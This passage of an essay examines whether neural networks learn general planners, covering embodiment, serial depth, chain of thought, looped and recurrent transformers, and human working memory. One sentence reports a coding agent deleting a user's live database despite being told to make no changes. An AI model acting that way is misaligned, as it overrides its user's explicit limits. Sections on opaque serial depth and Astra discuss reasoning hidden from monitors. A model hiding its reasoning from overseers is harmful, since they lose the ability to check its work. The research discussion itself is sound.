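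Learners still benefit from seeing situations that they themselves find difficult. *RECALL* (2026) found that, for the same amount of extra data, demonstrations that began where a robot was uncertain improved its performance more than demonstrations from the usual starting positions.

### Code as an environment

In 2025, developers began training language models on long tasks in which the models act. OpenAI, for example, trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, in which a model can edit a program, run its tests and revise it until they pass. If the model makes a bad edit, it next reads an error message and has to deal with the problem it created. Other agents look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard.

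A coding agent works in a closed loop without a physical body. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense their environment and act on it, but they also expect them to have a form with physical constraints and a lasting identity. A coding agent does sense and act on its environment, but it barely meets the expectations about form and identity.

The digital loop is also less demanding than the physical one. A computer usually stays as it is until the next command, while a cup keeps falling as a person decides how to catch it. A coding agent therefore doesn't face the feedback delay that forward models compensate for in movement. It can also test a change instead of predicting its effect, and in training, developers can restore the files after every failed attempt, whereas an animal that misjudges a ledge may not get another attempt. Easily repeated trials reduce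 the pressure to simulate an action before taking it, but some pressure remains because an agent has limited time and can ruin an attempt by deleting something it needs.

Outside training, a mistake may be permanent. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes, though he was able to recover the data. The agent had nothing to lose either way, because its reward came from its developers and not from a body it had to keep alive.

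### Planning without a body

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that people and current AI systems acquire knowledge in opposite orders. A child handles fragile things before learning the word "fragile", while a model begins with the word. They expect knowledge gained through action to be important for robots and for interacting smoothly with people. But they say it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits. They think active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of things such as space.

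Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. Every such example also has living cells and a long line of ancestors, so we can't tell from the examples which of these is essential. Children with muscle diseases that prevent them from ever walking typically develop normal intelligence. But they can still look around, talk and ask other people to do things, and their brains evolved to control movement, so their case shows only that a child can develop normal intelligence without much of the usual physical experience.

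In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested language models on puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks. Llama 3.1 405B solved 63 per cent of them, but almost none when misleading words replaced the names of the actions. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was also trained with rewards, solved 98 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and 53 per cent of those with misleading words. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a conventional planning program, but GPT-5 also did worse when the names were meaningless.

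These systems had no bodies, so a body isn't necessary for this kind of planning. But the puzzles came with complete descriptions, and models have had more trouble when they have to gather information themselves. In *Thinking in 360°* (2025), models had to turn and look around a scene to find something, and two trained on internet data succeeded only 2.5 and 11.6 per cent of the time. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) tested agents that explored a map piece by piece. The agents planned routes better when they kept a structured record of what they had seen, and a larger or newer model was not enough by itself.

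Nobody gave Benito a complete list of available houses, so part of his job was to gather information. Wentworth set this aside, among other parts of problem-solving, to concentrate on search. A text-trained model's lack of a body is a better reason to doubt that it will gather information as people do than to doubt that it can find a plan once it has the information.

Whether human planning came from having a body now makes little difference to the estimate of a general planner. With the last section's values, copying from text and rewarded problem-solving give a probability of 0.65 even without a shared cause. If doubts about bodies cut c from 0.3 to 0.1, the overall estimate falls by only 0.01. Someone who thinks planning requires a body would instead lower p and k, but the results on planning problems count against that view. Training agents in a loop exposes networks to some of the pressures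 people face. If this raises q from 0.7 to 0.8 and c stays at 0.3, the estimate rises from 0.67 to 0.70.

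## Serial depth, recurrence and chain of thought

Trying out a plan in imagination takes many sequential steps. A brain can keep such a sequence going by feeding its activity back into itself. A transformer can't do this within a forward pass, because its stack of layers is fixed. Even if training pushes a network towards planning, it may have too few sequential steps to carry it out.

### A hundred steps in half a second

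In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can do complex tasks, such as recognising an object in a picture, in a few hundred milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per step, a half-second task leaves time for only 100 steps in a row. Feldman later named this the 100-step constraint. Computer programs for the same tasks needed millions of steps, so the brain must do most of the work in parallel.

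The limit applies only to quick tasks. Connections in the cortex form loops, so activity can keep circulating after the input has gone. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same three-dimensional shape. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of angle between the two, as though they were turning one shape in their minds. Half a turn adds three seconds, or 600 steps at 5 milliseconds each. A ten-second thought has time for 2,000 such steps, or 500 if each useful step takes 20 milliseconds. Turning a shape in the mind doesn't seem to need words, but people often talk silently to themselves when they plan, and this may help them as written reasoning helps a language model.

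### Running out of layers

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe the brain as a system with a state that it keeps updating:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here s is the state, x is the latest input and f is the rule that combines them. The same machinery computes f at every update, so the number of updates has no fixed limit.

In a transformer, a layer can use only what lower layers produced for the current token and earlier ones. If layer 6 computes the state after one event, only layer 7 or a higher one can combine that state with the next event. Each update therefore needs a higher layer than the last, until there are no layers left.

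In one of Mozer and colleagues' examples, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes advised on footwear for a river bank and then said that this bank would very likely have a cash machine. They say newer models are much less prone to this error. Research on a smaller model suggests why the error occurs. Its early layers left "bank" ambiguous and only its later layers settled on the river, so the early layers couldn't use that conclusion when the model processed the words that followed.

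In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues tested whether the order of the layers was the problem. They asked models two-part questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" A model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up Yoko Ono, and if it identifies him too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. When a model failed, the researchers copied its internal activity from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For up to 66 per cent of the failed questions, at least one copy produced the right answer. They tried many pairs of layers, so some of these successes may be luck. But the result is good evidence that models often contained the facts they needed but couldn't retrieve them in the layers that remained.

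Transformers avoid much of this trouble by looking back at the original text instead of carrying a running summary. They can also combine updates in parallel, as Liu and colleagues found with the light switch.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure how much serial reasoning a network can do without writing anything down. They break the network's calculation into elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one. The depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from an input to an output. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain between one point that people can read, such as a token, and the next.

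Formally, a network's serial depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, any network would count as shallow, because a huge table could list the answer to every possible input. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the researchers build one that works and measure its depth, which gives an upper bound.

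They illustrate the method with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. All four units do this at the same time, so the layer adds 2 to the depth.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four signals by their weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and replaces a negative sum with zero (1), which adds 4.
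- The output multiplies four signals (1) and adds the products (2), which adds 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest, with 1 billion weights, to 11,662 in the largest, with 27 billion. These figures are for the longest text that each model accepts, but doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound.

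The figure of 11,662 is a count of single additions and multiplications, while each of Feldman's 100 steps is a neuron combining thousands of signals, so the two aren't directly comparable. If a neuron with 8,000 synapses only weighted its inputs, added them up and applied a threshold, the same method would give it a depth of 15 operations: one multiplication, 13 rounds of addition in pairs and one threshold. A half-second task would then have a depth of about 1,500, and a ten-second thought about 30,000. This conversion is very crude, since real neurons do more than add and much of their activity is noisy, but it suggests that one forward pass is more like a moment's thought than like working through a problem.

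### How the design changes the depth

Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and R the number of steps of unwritten reasoning in the last row. The logarithms in the table are the numbers of rounds needed to add values in pairs. The example uses L = 60, T = 1,000, D = 4,096 and R = 1,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the proportions between the rows are meaningful.

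| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,320 |
| Recurrent blocks in place of attention | (L + T) × log D | 12,720 |
| Unwritten, or latent, reasoning | L × R × (log T + log D) | 1,320,000 |

A recurrent block passes information from each token to the next, so a chain of operations can run across the whole text as well as up the layers. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Each step goes through the entire stack, so the depth multiplies. If a model could also store unreadable notes and keep revising them from one task to the next, the depth would have no limit in terms of L, T and D.

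The measure depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text alone. They expect chain of thought to be fairly readable as long as training on human writing shapes it more than rewards do. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a specific measure, as part of a proposal that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

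### Search on a fixed budget

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov argues that a network with little time to compute probably won't use it to search. Human programmers tend to look for a short program that solves a problem exactly, and when computing time doesn't matter, the shortest program is usually a search. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The program is very short, but sorting ten items takes 3.6 million shuffles on average.

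Vendrov describes gradient descent as solving a different problem, that of finding the best approximate solution within fixed limits of, say, 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Each candidate plan a network evaluates uses operations that could have improved a direct answer. He therefore expects training to produce something like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

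He limits the argument in two ways. It doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour, since a thermostat works towards a goal without comparing candidates, and networks might learn much more elaborate kinds of control. Search may also work better where there are few regularities to exploit, such as when every training maze is random.

Wentworth objected, as he did to Shah, that this describes only brute force. He argued that people working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed that they might directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which he said he would call "not very search-like". He then added a note that by "search" he meant evaluating many candidates. Wentworth's later post brought Vendrov still closer to agreeing with him.

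After these clarifications, they disagree about much less. Both think that brute force is a poor use of a fixed budget. But even an efficient planner has to propose something, notice what is wrong with it and revise it, in that order. If one round takes 10 of Vendrov's 50 steps, the network can complete only five rounds, though it can examine many options in parallel in each. A model gets more steps by writing more tokens, so Vendrov's argument is strongest for a single forward pass. He was writing in 2022, before developers trained models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

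### Planning that resists parallel work

Computer scientists have studied which problems parallel computation can speed up. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards along the way. The planner must find the choice of actions with the highest expected reward.

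In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. A very shallow circuit for it would yield shallow circuits for all problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps, including those in which each step seems to need the result of the one before. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, although nobody has proved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

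The result is about exact solutions to the hardest cases as problems grow, and people don't solve those in their heads either. It also depends on actions having uncertain outcomes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in the same paper that planning is easy to parallelise when every outcome is known. A circuit can find a 100-step route through a maze in seven rounds by joining short routes in pairs, just as a network can join the instructions to a simple machine. Routes and puzzles are therefore much better suited to a forward pass than Benito's jobs, where he could never be sure what a landlord would answer.

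### Three moves deep in one pass

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the hand-written search that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and proposes a move in one forward pass.

The researchers chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on both versions and copied the activity for a single square from the altered version into the original. If the network became much less likely to find the right move, that square's activity had mattered. In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply.

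One component in a later layer carried information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Cutting this single link did more damage than cutting all of the component's other links. A small readout trained on the network's activity identified the player's move on the next turn with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network clearly favoured one line.

This is better evidence of look-ahead than strong play would be, since a network could play well by recognising familiar patterns. But puzzles with one forced line are an easy case for planning. A 2025 follow-up by Diogo Cruz found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, though how it did so varied a lot between positions. None of these experiments changed the goal. The network's knowledge is about winning at chess, so it may be no easier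 to redirect to a different goal than Stockfish is.

### Planning while pacing

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for the game in 2019. It has three layers, runs them three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learns from reward alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game.

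In a 2024 paper, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed a version they had trained with 1.29 million weights. On difficult levels, the network sometimes walked in circles before doing anything useful. It paced less when the researchers gave it extra time before its first move, which suggests that pacing was a way of getting more computing steps. They also trained simple readouts that predicted its future moves from its internal state, and they could control what it did next by using the same readouts to change that state. After they modified the network, it could also play on boards larger than the 10-by-10 grids it had trained on.

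In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found that the network stored, for each square, a prediction of the direction in which it would step or push a box from there. They could make it take a longer route by writing that route into its internal state. During training, these plans appeared at about the same point as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. The network appeared to plan by searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

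Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out part of the mechanism, also in 2025. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a planned path square by square. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and deletes the last few steps, which lets another path take over.

This small network is the clearest known case of ordinary training producing something that people would recognise as a planner. It also fits both sides of the earlier argument. The network had few weights and trained on hundreds of thousands of different levels, the conditions in which Wentworth expects a general method. The puzzles were randomly generated and had few shortcuts, which is close to the exception that Vendrov allowed. The planner accepts new walls, boxes and targets, but its goal is always to get the boxes on to the targets. Unlike a transformer's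 forward pass, the network had a state that it could keep improving before it made a move.

### Recurrence through text

When a transformer writes a token, that token becomes part of its next input and goes through all the layers again. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can work through 60,000 layers in a row, as long as the information it needs to carry forward fits into the text. This makes chain of thought a form of recurrence, whether or not the text resembles a person's reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that in mid-2023 the company saw the first results that convinced it that it could scale up training for this kind of reasoning.

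*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, examines what a transformer loses without its written reasoning. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any circuit can reach if its depth stays the same as the input grows. Running a transformer once, or any fixed number of times, amounts to such a circuit. Three theorems follow:

- If a model's accuracy is above the ceiling and someone replaces its reasoning with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
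- No computation of fixed depth can produce a close imitation of that reasoning, so its steps must build on one another.
- Once the reasoning is complete, one further pass is enough to read off the answer.

These results hold however the model was trained, and they don't require the reasoning to be honest or even readable.

The main test can be pictured as tracking the rotations of a 20-sided die, which can fit the same space in 60 orientations. The model receives a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation, so guessing is right 1.7 per cent of the time. The order of the rotations matters, and no known method of fixed depth can account for it in lists of any length. Combining the rotations in pairs works, but the number of rounds grows with the list. If a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits is correct, a fixed-depth model can do no better than guessing on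 long lists.

Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, accuracy dropped to 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. Writing down only some of the orientations didn't help, because the networks failed to learn the larger jumps between them. Networks trained to answer without writing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

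By that standard, a large model should manage a short list easily in one pass. But Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, got at most 3 per cent right without written reasoning, even with four rotations described in ordinary language. With written reasoning, it got 62 per cent right for four rotations and 29 per cent for eight. The small networks had trained only on this task, which was presumably unfamiliar to Qwen. Unfamiliar problems are the relevant case for a general planner, and on those a model may be able to do far less in one pass than its depth allows.

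The researchers also removed the reasoning from models solving competition mathematics. Four models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on one set of problems, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on a harder one. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made almost no difference, but shuffling its individual tokens was as harmful as deleting all of it. Evidently, some sentence in the finished text contained the answer, and the serial work had gone into producing that text.

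Each token of text can carry much less information than a model's internal state. A choice among 131,072 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas an internal state of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits. Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning an inefficient workaround. They think it is fine to talk to yourself while doing calculus, but odd to have to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related.

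### Loops without words

Developers can give a transformer more steps by running some of its layers several times before it produces each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues did this in 2025 with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that can repeat a block of layers dozens of times. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn's reasoning improved with up to 50 loops, where it used as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights. Each loop takes extra time and, with standard methods, extra memory.

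Looping a model's layers seems to improve its reasoning more than its recall of facts. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes an experiment with a 12-layer model that could run each layer up to three times. It scored 22 per cent higher on mathematics than the same model without loops, and 6.4 per cent higher than an ordinary 36-layer model that used as much computation. Looping hardly improved its answers to questions about everyday situations, because repeating a calculation doesn't supply a missing fact.

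More loops don't always help. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls the gains from adding loops unreliable, and a looped model released in July 2026 with 20 billion weights uses only two loops. Looping also doesn't make a transformer recurrent in the way that a brain is. It makes the stack of layers taller, but the state still moves up from layer to layer as the text goes on and eventually reaches the top. This limit may have exceptions. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that if loops share stored results in certain ways, unwritten reasoning can grow with the length of the text, and the tokens could then be mere filler.

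Other designs pass information from one token to the next inside the network. In *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026), a layer can use what it has already computed for earlier tokens. A six-layer version predicted text slightly better than ordinary transformers with 6, 12 or 24 layers and the same number of weights.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed the network's final internal state back to the bottom layer along with the written token. Training this way from the start would be slow, because tokens would have to be processed one at a time. They therefore trained the model normally for most of the run, then had it process each text two or three times, using the states from one pass as inputs to the next. The feedback became unstable over longer stretches when training used only one or two passes, but using three passes in 3 per cent of the batches kept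 it stable. Models with a billion weights matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning.

Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't increase the total number of steps, since each token still takes one pass through the stack. But it changes how many of those steps people can read. In an ordinary transformer, information can return to the bottom layer only through a token. Here, a chain of unwritten steps can continue from token to token, so opaque serial depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, grows as it does in latent reasoning.

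### The depth of Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth. Pachocki replied on X that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so this gives only a ratio. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, which quotes his statement, guesses that Astra runs its repeated layers three or four times. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) adds that Pachocki promised more details later. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and the September statement can't establish that model's depth.

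Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, says that repeating layers adds hidden computation, as extra layers do, but doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more concerned, because OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and be able to raise it easily, whereas adding layers to a finished transformer is harder. Geoffrey Irving, also an AI safety researcher, reports that the circuit complexity experts he consulted think a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

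Depth only partly determines how much a model can do before it writes anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. That length has taken about twice as long to double as it has for models allowed to reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

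Astra seems to be an exception. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* combines 19 mostly artificial tasks and puts Astra's odds of solving a problem without written reasoning at 8.6 times those of the next best model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates its time horizon at 9, 19 or 150 minutes, depending on how it treats tests that are too easy for the model, so the absolute level is very uncertain. If Pachocki's statement is right, most of this improvement over GPT-4 came from making better use of a similar number of steps.

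### One pass or many

The prediction that a trained network will contain a general planner could mean that the planner runs within a single forward pass, or that the model plans by writing and rereading its own text. The human case supports the second reading more, because people usually take much longer than half a second to plan for an unfamiliar goal.

For a single pass, the limit on serial steps is strong evidence against a general planner, although the chess results show that some look-ahead fits within one pass. If the limit lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2, q from 0.8 to 0.3 and k, the chance of acquiring the ability from human text, from 0.3 to 0.1, and c stays at 0.3, the estimate is 0.29. For a model that can write out its reasoning, the limit largely disappears. The Sokoban network is a reason to raise p slightly for such a model, to 0.55, which moves the estimate from 0.70 to 0.72.

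This also complicates Wentworth's proposal to find a network's search process and give it a new goal. If a model plans by writing, the weights may contain only a procedure for taking the next step, while the current subgoal and the results so far are in the text. Engineers could then change a subgoal by editing a sentence, which is far easier than editing the weights. But models don't always write down what influences them, so the edited sentence might not contain the goal the model is acting on. Designs that carry more of their state forward without words would move the plan back inside the network, where researchers would have to find it, as they did in the Sokoban player.

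## Working memory and long context windows

When a model writes out a plan, every word of it stays in the context window, the text the model can consult at one time. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 models accepted a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person planning without pen and paper relies on working memory, which keeps only a few pieces of information ready for use and easily loses a new phone number. If people plan with subgoals and rough outlines only because they can't hold more in mind, a network with such a large context window may not need to.

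### About four items

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind. Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but four chunks. Someone who knows the American emergency number and James Bond will already know the first two. The limit also varies with the material. People can recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* puts the limit at three to five items when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory.

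Working memory also fades quickly. In 1959, Lloyd and Margaret Peterson showed people three consonants and then had them count backwards. After 18 seconds, people could recall the consonants only about a tenth of the time. But three years later, Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood found that people forgot almost nothing on their first trial. On later trials, letters from earlier ones caused much of the forgetting, an effect psychologists call proactive interference.

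In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words, then tested them on one word from each. They made more errors with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely one that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen, but had lost track of which word belonged where.

### Solving a Rubik's cube

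A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion configurations. Each step allows 18 possible moves, so a person looking 20 moves ahead would have to consider about 10^25 sequences. People solve the cube by dividing the job into subgoals, such as completing one layer, then the middle, then the rest. Within a layer, they place one piece at a time, using a memorised sequence of perhaps eight turns that leaves the finished part intact.

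A person solving a Rubik's Cube needs to keep four items in mind at any moment: the current stage, the piece to move, the place where it belongs, and the sequence of turns that will take it there. The eight turns in the sequence count as one chunk because the solver has practised them until they are automatic, and the solver can see the progress so far on the cube. Reducing the load on memory in this way makes the solution longer. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) reports that the fastest human methods take around 50 moves, although 20 are always enough.

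### Three limits and what they produced

Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, uses the cube in a broader argument. He proposes that the features people regard as marks of intelligence are solutions to problems with three limits, which machines don't have to share:

- People have little time. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive to see them, and even a whole life offers less than a million hours of experience. People therefore need strong assumptions that let them learn quickly.
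- People have one brain each, with a fixed amount of computing power. They make the most of it by breaking problems into parts and reusing partial solutions.
- People can't copy the contents of one brain into another. They developed language, teaching and institutions instead, which let knowledge build up over generations.

Human limits on time, computation and communication make one another worse. A short life leaves less time to compute, and slow communication makes it hard to share the computation with other people. AI developers can buy more data and processors, and copy a trained network in full.

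Griffiths says that forming subgoals is a result of limited computation and not a necessary part of intelligence. A system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal. He describes the trade-off using rational metareasoning, a theory of how to choose what to think about. It values a way of thinking by the expected result of the action it leads to, minus a penalty for the computation used. If a solver finds a 50-move solution with 100 units of thought and a 20-move solution with a million, the extra thought saves 30 moves, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.00003 moves per unit. A person should use subgoals at almost any realistic penalty, while a machine with abundant computation, and so a very small penalty, might not.

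If subgoals are mainly a way to save computation, a network with plenty of computation could plan directly for one fixed goal and never need to accept goals as inputs. This is a problem for Wentworth's argument from recursion, which is his reason for expecting planners to accept them.

Griffiths's examples are weaker than the general point. He notes that Go experts find some AI play alien because they can't identify the goals behind particular moves, but a program may have subgoals that people fail to recognise. He also describes the computer solution to Rubik's Cube as a gigantic lookup table of shortest paths. A table with one byte for each configuration would take up 43 million terabytes. Even with enormous computing power, the researchers who proved in 2010 that 20 moves are enough had to break the problem up, grouping the configurations into large sets and using symmetry to skip most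 of them.

### Planning with a simplified map

Experiments provide good evidence that people leave things out when they plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) had people move a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles. The obstacles, start and goal changed position every time. Afterwards, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

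The researchers compared these ratings with the best possible simplified map. They defined a map's value as the result of using its plan in the real maze, minus the number of obstacles on the map. Suppose a plan that ignores all seven obstacles takes 20 steps because it keeps running into one of them. Adding that obstacle to the map shortens the route to 14 steps, and adding the other six changes nothing. If each step and each remembered obstacle subtracts 1, the empty map has a value of −20, the map with one obstacle −15 and the complete map −21.

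In the first experiment, with 161 people and twelve mazes, the theory predicted awareness well. When its predicted probability that an obstacle was on the map rose by one standard deviation, awareness rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also grouped the 84 obstacles by whether the theory included them and by whether people were more or less aware of them. The association between the two groupings was large by the usual convention (w = 0.52). The result held when the obstacles disappeared after the first move, so people had to plan the whole route in advance.

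A harder test used obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best one. For each obstacle, 78 people said which of two positions it had been in. An increase of one standard deviation in the theory's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Ho and colleagues then checked whether looking at the maze or moving through it explained this. They showed the same patterns to people who were only waiting for a red dot, and had others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The theory still predicted memory after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. In another version, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, and they mostly uncovered the ones the theory included.

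Ho and colleagues found the best simplified map by planning with every possible one, 128 for each maze with seven obstacles, but they say they don't think people do this. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out that judging a simplified map this way takes more work than planning with the full one, which defeats the purpose of simplifying. They propose that people start with a nearly empty map and imagine following a route. When the next step would hit an obstacle, people add it to the map and plan again from there. They gradually forget obstacles they no longer need.

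This resembles the relaxation Wentworth describes, in which a planner ignores most constraints and brings them back as needed. It also fits people's behaviour better than the best-map theory. In the two experiments where people uncovered obstacles, its predictions correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the best-map theory. The two predicted people's memory of the mazes almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

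Chen and colleagues then designed a task in which the theories made opposite predictions. People judged which of five bins a ball would fall into after bouncing off several objects. The ball was certain to hit some objects that didn't affect which bin it landed in, and had a 50% chance of hitting others that affected it a lot. People better remembered the objects the ball was certain to hit. The step-by-step account's predictions correlated with their memory at 0.84, and the best-map theory's at −0.65. So people simplify, but their maps seem to contain what they come across while imagining a route, which isn't always what matters most. Both tasks used still pictures with a few objects, which are much simpler than Benito's jobs.

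When Chen and colleagues compared planning methods on 40 random mazes, the step-by-step method was the most efficient under most assumptions about how demanding computation and memory are. But planning with the complete map did better when computation was demanding and remembering obstacles was easy. A network with a million-token context window might be in the same situation, if it can use everything in its window equally well.

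### When old values get in the way

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the human experiments on interference to test language models. A model read a stream of pairs, such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger", in which up to 46 categories kept receiving new values. It then had to report the last value listed for each category. The whole stream was in its context window.

Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates per category doubled, over a range from 3 to 400. Nearly all the medium-sized models dropped from perfect scores to zero, while the largest remained fairly accurate. Wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category, as in human proactive interference. With very many updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

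A longer stream also means more text to search, so the researchers ran a version that kept the length fixed and varied only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but was right less than 5 per cent of the time when asked about 46. Across 30 models, larger ones resisted interference better, while context window length made no detectable difference.

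Telling a model to forget the earlier values hardly helped, and many of its wrong answers were then values from just before the instruction. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier updates, which made those updates look like a finished task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

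Wang and Sun contrast the models with people, whose recall levels off as interference grows. The comparison is loose because the human evidence comes from earlier experiments. A person with the text in front of them could look for the last entry, but someone who had heard it once could hardly keep 46 values in mind. The tests ended in May 2025, and newer models may do much better. A model that can run code could also avoid the problem by writing a few lines. Still, the results show that a fact can be in a model's context window without the model being able to use it.

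### Finding the letter and misreading it

In the n-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "t, k, t" is a match. The last letter of "t, k, r, t" is a lure, because the earlier t is three places back. Both people and language models get worse as n grows and are especially likely to mistake lures for matches.

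One possible reason language models do poorly on n-back tasks is that they don't understand the task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) found that a weak model given 2-back instructions consistently did 1-back instead. A better model began correctly but drifted towards 1-back as its errors accumulated. Llama 3.1 70B did the right task throughout. After practice examples of increasing difficulty, it retrieved the correct letter 72 per cent of the time even at 10-back, far beyond what most people can do. Reciting the most recent letters at each step also helped, even for weak models.

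In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) examined the internals of 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. In the 2-back task, where each letter must be compared with the one two places earlier, the typical model wrongly accepted 79 per cent of lures one place away from the target, but only 4 per cent of other letters that didn't match. Misunderstanding the task wasn't the main problem, since comparison with a different number of places back explained the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases.

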